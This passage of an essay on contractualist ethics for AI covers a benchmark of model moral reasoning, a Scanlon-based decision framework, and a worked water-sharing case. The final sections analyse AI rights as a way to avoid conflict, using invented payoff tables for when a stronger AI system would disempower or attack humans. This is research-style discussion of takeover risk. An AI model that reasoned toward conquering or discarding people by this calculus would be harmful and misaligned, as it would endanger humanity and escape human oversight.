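Gauthier's theory came last in both columns. Its gaps with Kant's and Bentham's theories were statistically significant in the reasoning scores. The researchers suggest that models may handle those two theories better because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how developers train the models.

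Each theory had its own criteria, however, so Gauthier's may have been harder to meet. The reasoning scores are also weaker evidence for models that companies do not publish, because the researchers often had only a summary of those models' reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.8 for its reasoning under Gauthier's theory and 67.3 for its final answers, and the summaries may explain much of that gap. The models also date from 2025. Still, a developer who tells a model to reason like Gauthier's bargainers should check that it does, since scores for final answers ranged from 55.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 78.3 for GPT-5.

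### Comparing objections instead of gains

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, turn Scanlon's theory into a formal procedure for household assistants and robots. On Scanlon's account, an action is permissible if people can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A reason for rejecting a principle has to meet three conditions:

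- It is personal, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone affected.
- It is individual, so nobody may add up small burdens on many people.
- It is generic, so anyone in the same position could give it.

The procedure weights each reason by how strongly the action promotes or violates one of a person's values. It drops reasons below a threshold, builds an argument for or against the action from each remaining reason, and adopts the conclusion of the strongest argument.

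Suppose an assistant knows that a woman has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell her partner. Her privacy has a weight of 3. Telling him would serve his autonomy by helping him make better-informed choices, but his autonomy has a weight of only 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. Ten curious relatives with a weight of 2 each would not change this, but her consent would, because it cancels the privacy argument. If the two weights were equal, the arguments would defeat each other and the procedure would give no verdict.

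Bargaining power has no role here, since a person's objection can be strong even if he has no power to act on it. But someone has to set the weights, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by adjusting their own weights. When people are absent or unable to speak, designers or another AI system must guess how much they mind. The framework has not been tested beyond the worked example.

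### One case under each standard

Iris and Paul have neighboring fields, and by local custom each gets half the water from a stream. Paul is in the hospital with no money and no friends nearby, and he will never learn what happens to his beans. Iris's AI assistant controls the valves. It could divert Paul's water to Iris, which would earn her $60 and cost Paul $200. Or it could give Paul's beans some of her water during a heat wave, which would cost her $5 and save him $100.

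Paul has nothing to offer in return for help, so under Gauthier's standard the assistant has no duty to help him. Whether the assistant may take his water depends on whom the proviso protects. If the proviso protects everyone, Iris may not better herself at Paul's expense. But Gauthier thought people have reason to observe it only toward those they expect to cooperate with. Iris expects nothing from Paul, so on that reading the assistant may take the water.

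In a simulated bargain, Paul is on the list, and he would want at least $200 for his water. Iris would pay at most $60, so the assistant leaves the water alone. This assumes that the custom holds until Paul waives it, just as the rule against damaging property holds in Hank's case. If the simulation instead started from what Iris would do without an agreement, she would already be taking the water and Paul would have to pay her to stop, so being on the list would not help him.

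Paul's place on the list does not get him help either. Helping him would leave Iris $5 worse off, so an agreement that must benefit both of them cannot include it. The prompt also rules out the insurance argument, because it tells the model that the decision need not set a precedent. If the neighbors were choosing a lasting rule, Iris would accept a duty to water a sick neighbor's crops as long as she expected to need such help more than once for every twenty times she gave it. (A model might recommend helping Paul anyway, because it imagined a kinder Iris.)

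Under the framework based on Scanlon, the assistant compares what each person has at stake. If losing the beans weighs 3 for Paul, and Iris's profit and her $5 weigh 1 each, the assistant leaves Paul's water alone and also waters his beans.

| | May the assistant take Paul's water? | Must it water his beans? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, if the proviso protects only likely partners | Yes | No |
| Gauthier, if the proviso protects everyone | No | No |
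| Simulated bargain, starting from the custom | No | No |
| Framework based on Scanlon | No | Yes |

Including a powerless person among the parties to an agreement can secure a duty of restraint toward them without securing a duty to aid them. To secure aid as well, an AI developer must either have the parties choose a rule before they know who will need aid, or compare the parties' needs directly.

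### Rights to trade as a way to keep the peace

All of this assumes an AI system that does what its developers ask. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, consider AI systems whose own goals conflict with ours. They argue that under today's law, humans and such systems will probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying it, even though the conflict would do both great harm.

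Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* contrasts these rights with a right not to be needlessly harmed, which some animals have, and claims that this right would have little effect.

The following numbers, which are made up, illustrate why trade could matter more than protection.

| | Without trade | With trade |
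|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 5 each | 10 each |
| Only one attacks | 8 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 8 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 2 each | 2 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, since 8 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 0. The two farmers escaped a similar dilemma because a farmer who raided his neighbor had to fear raids in later years. Here a successful attack is permanent, so the victim cannot retaliate.

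A right not to be needlessly harmed might raise the AI system's payoff from peace from 5 to 6. But each side would still get 8 by attacking, and humans would still get 5 from peace, so both sides would attack. Trade gives each side something it would lose by destroying the other. If each gains 0.5 from trade in every round and weights each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, trade adds 5 in total. Peace is then worth 10, which is more than the 8 from attacking a peaceful partner.

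In the earlier bargains, the parties readily agreed to restraint and argued about what to add to it. Here a promise of restraint alone fails, and the parties keep the peace because they have further dealings with each other. But those dealings are trade rather than aid, and a right to make contracts doesn't help someone who has nothing to sell.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations and nation-states, which are also powerful and not human. They think contract rights in particular reduce the risk of conflict with AI for the same reason they reduce it within domestic economies and between nations. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because people run corporations, corporations need customers, and a court can usually seize a corporation's assets if it breaks the law. Human courts may have no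 such power over an AI system strong enough to ignore them, so the prospect of future trade would have to be its main reason to keep agreements.

Trade also does not entirely remove the danger in the example. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking first, because it gets 2 instead of 0. It keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Rights to trade make peace possible, but each side also needs some reason to trust the other. The earlier version's abstract claimed that AI rights could "avoid conflict", while the published article's abstract is appropriately cautious and claims only that they could help to reduce catastrophic risk.

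*Beyond Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts the argument and calls the situation without such rights a state of nature. It argues that relying only on control, through guardrails and imposed duties, may be dangerously unstable. Because it presents its case as strategic, not sentimental, people who think AI systems have no moral standing can accept it. But on a strategic case, either side loses its reason to respect the other's rights once trade is no longer worth more than conquest.

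### If one side becomes much stronger

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. As Grace (2023) explains in *We don’t trade with ants*, the reasoning is that humans are so much stronger that they could take anything an ant has, so they have no need to negotiate. She thinks this is broadly wrong and relies on a mistaken picture of trade as swapping things.

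Much of what people buy is work, which is harder to steal than goods. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning narrow pipes or keeping other insects off crops. We don't hire them because they can't understand an offer or promise to do a job. Humans can do both, so our failure to trade with ants is poor evidence that a much stronger AI system would refuse to trade with us.

But being able to trade doesn't guarantee that trade will remain worthwhile. Economists have long held that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specializes in what it does relatively well. They gain compared with leaving each other alone, but a strong party could also get rid of its partner and use the partner's resources. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 a day to an AI system, while the land and energy that support the person would be worth 10 a day to it in another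 use. Trading is better for the AI system than having no dealings, but taking the land and energy is better still.

An AI system's growing power can upset the balance by making victory easier and human work less valuable. The table shows the AI system's payoffs from the earlier example, adjusted for these effects.

| | Peace with trade | Attack on peaceful humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | 10 | 8 |
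| Victory becomes cheaper | 10 | 12 |
| Human work loses four-fifths of its value | 6 | 8 |
| Both changes | 6 | 12 |

Humans who foresee this have less reason to keep the peace in the meantime. If they expect the AI system to attack after five more rounds, peace is worth at most about 7 to them, less than the 8 they would get by attacking now. The AI system can work this out too. The rights may even hasten the AI system's attack, since an AI system that owns property can buy more computing power.

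Supporters can reply that AI systems currently depend on people to run power plants, make chips and repair machines. Nobody knows how soon they could do without us, but until then trade could keep the peace while people looked for more lasting protection. There may also be many AI systems with different goals. Some might value human partners enough to boycott any system that attacked people, as Carer did to protect Weak, though this works only if the attacker needs what the boycotters sell.

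Critics also conclude that developers should not build a very powerful AI system that has no concern for human welfare, even if humans look like good trading partners for it at first. A system that took account of everyone affected by its decisions, as in a simulated agreement, would have a reason to spare people who had nothing left to trade. Developers would have to instill that concern while they still could, because a self-interested system that no longer needed humans would gain nothing by adopting it.
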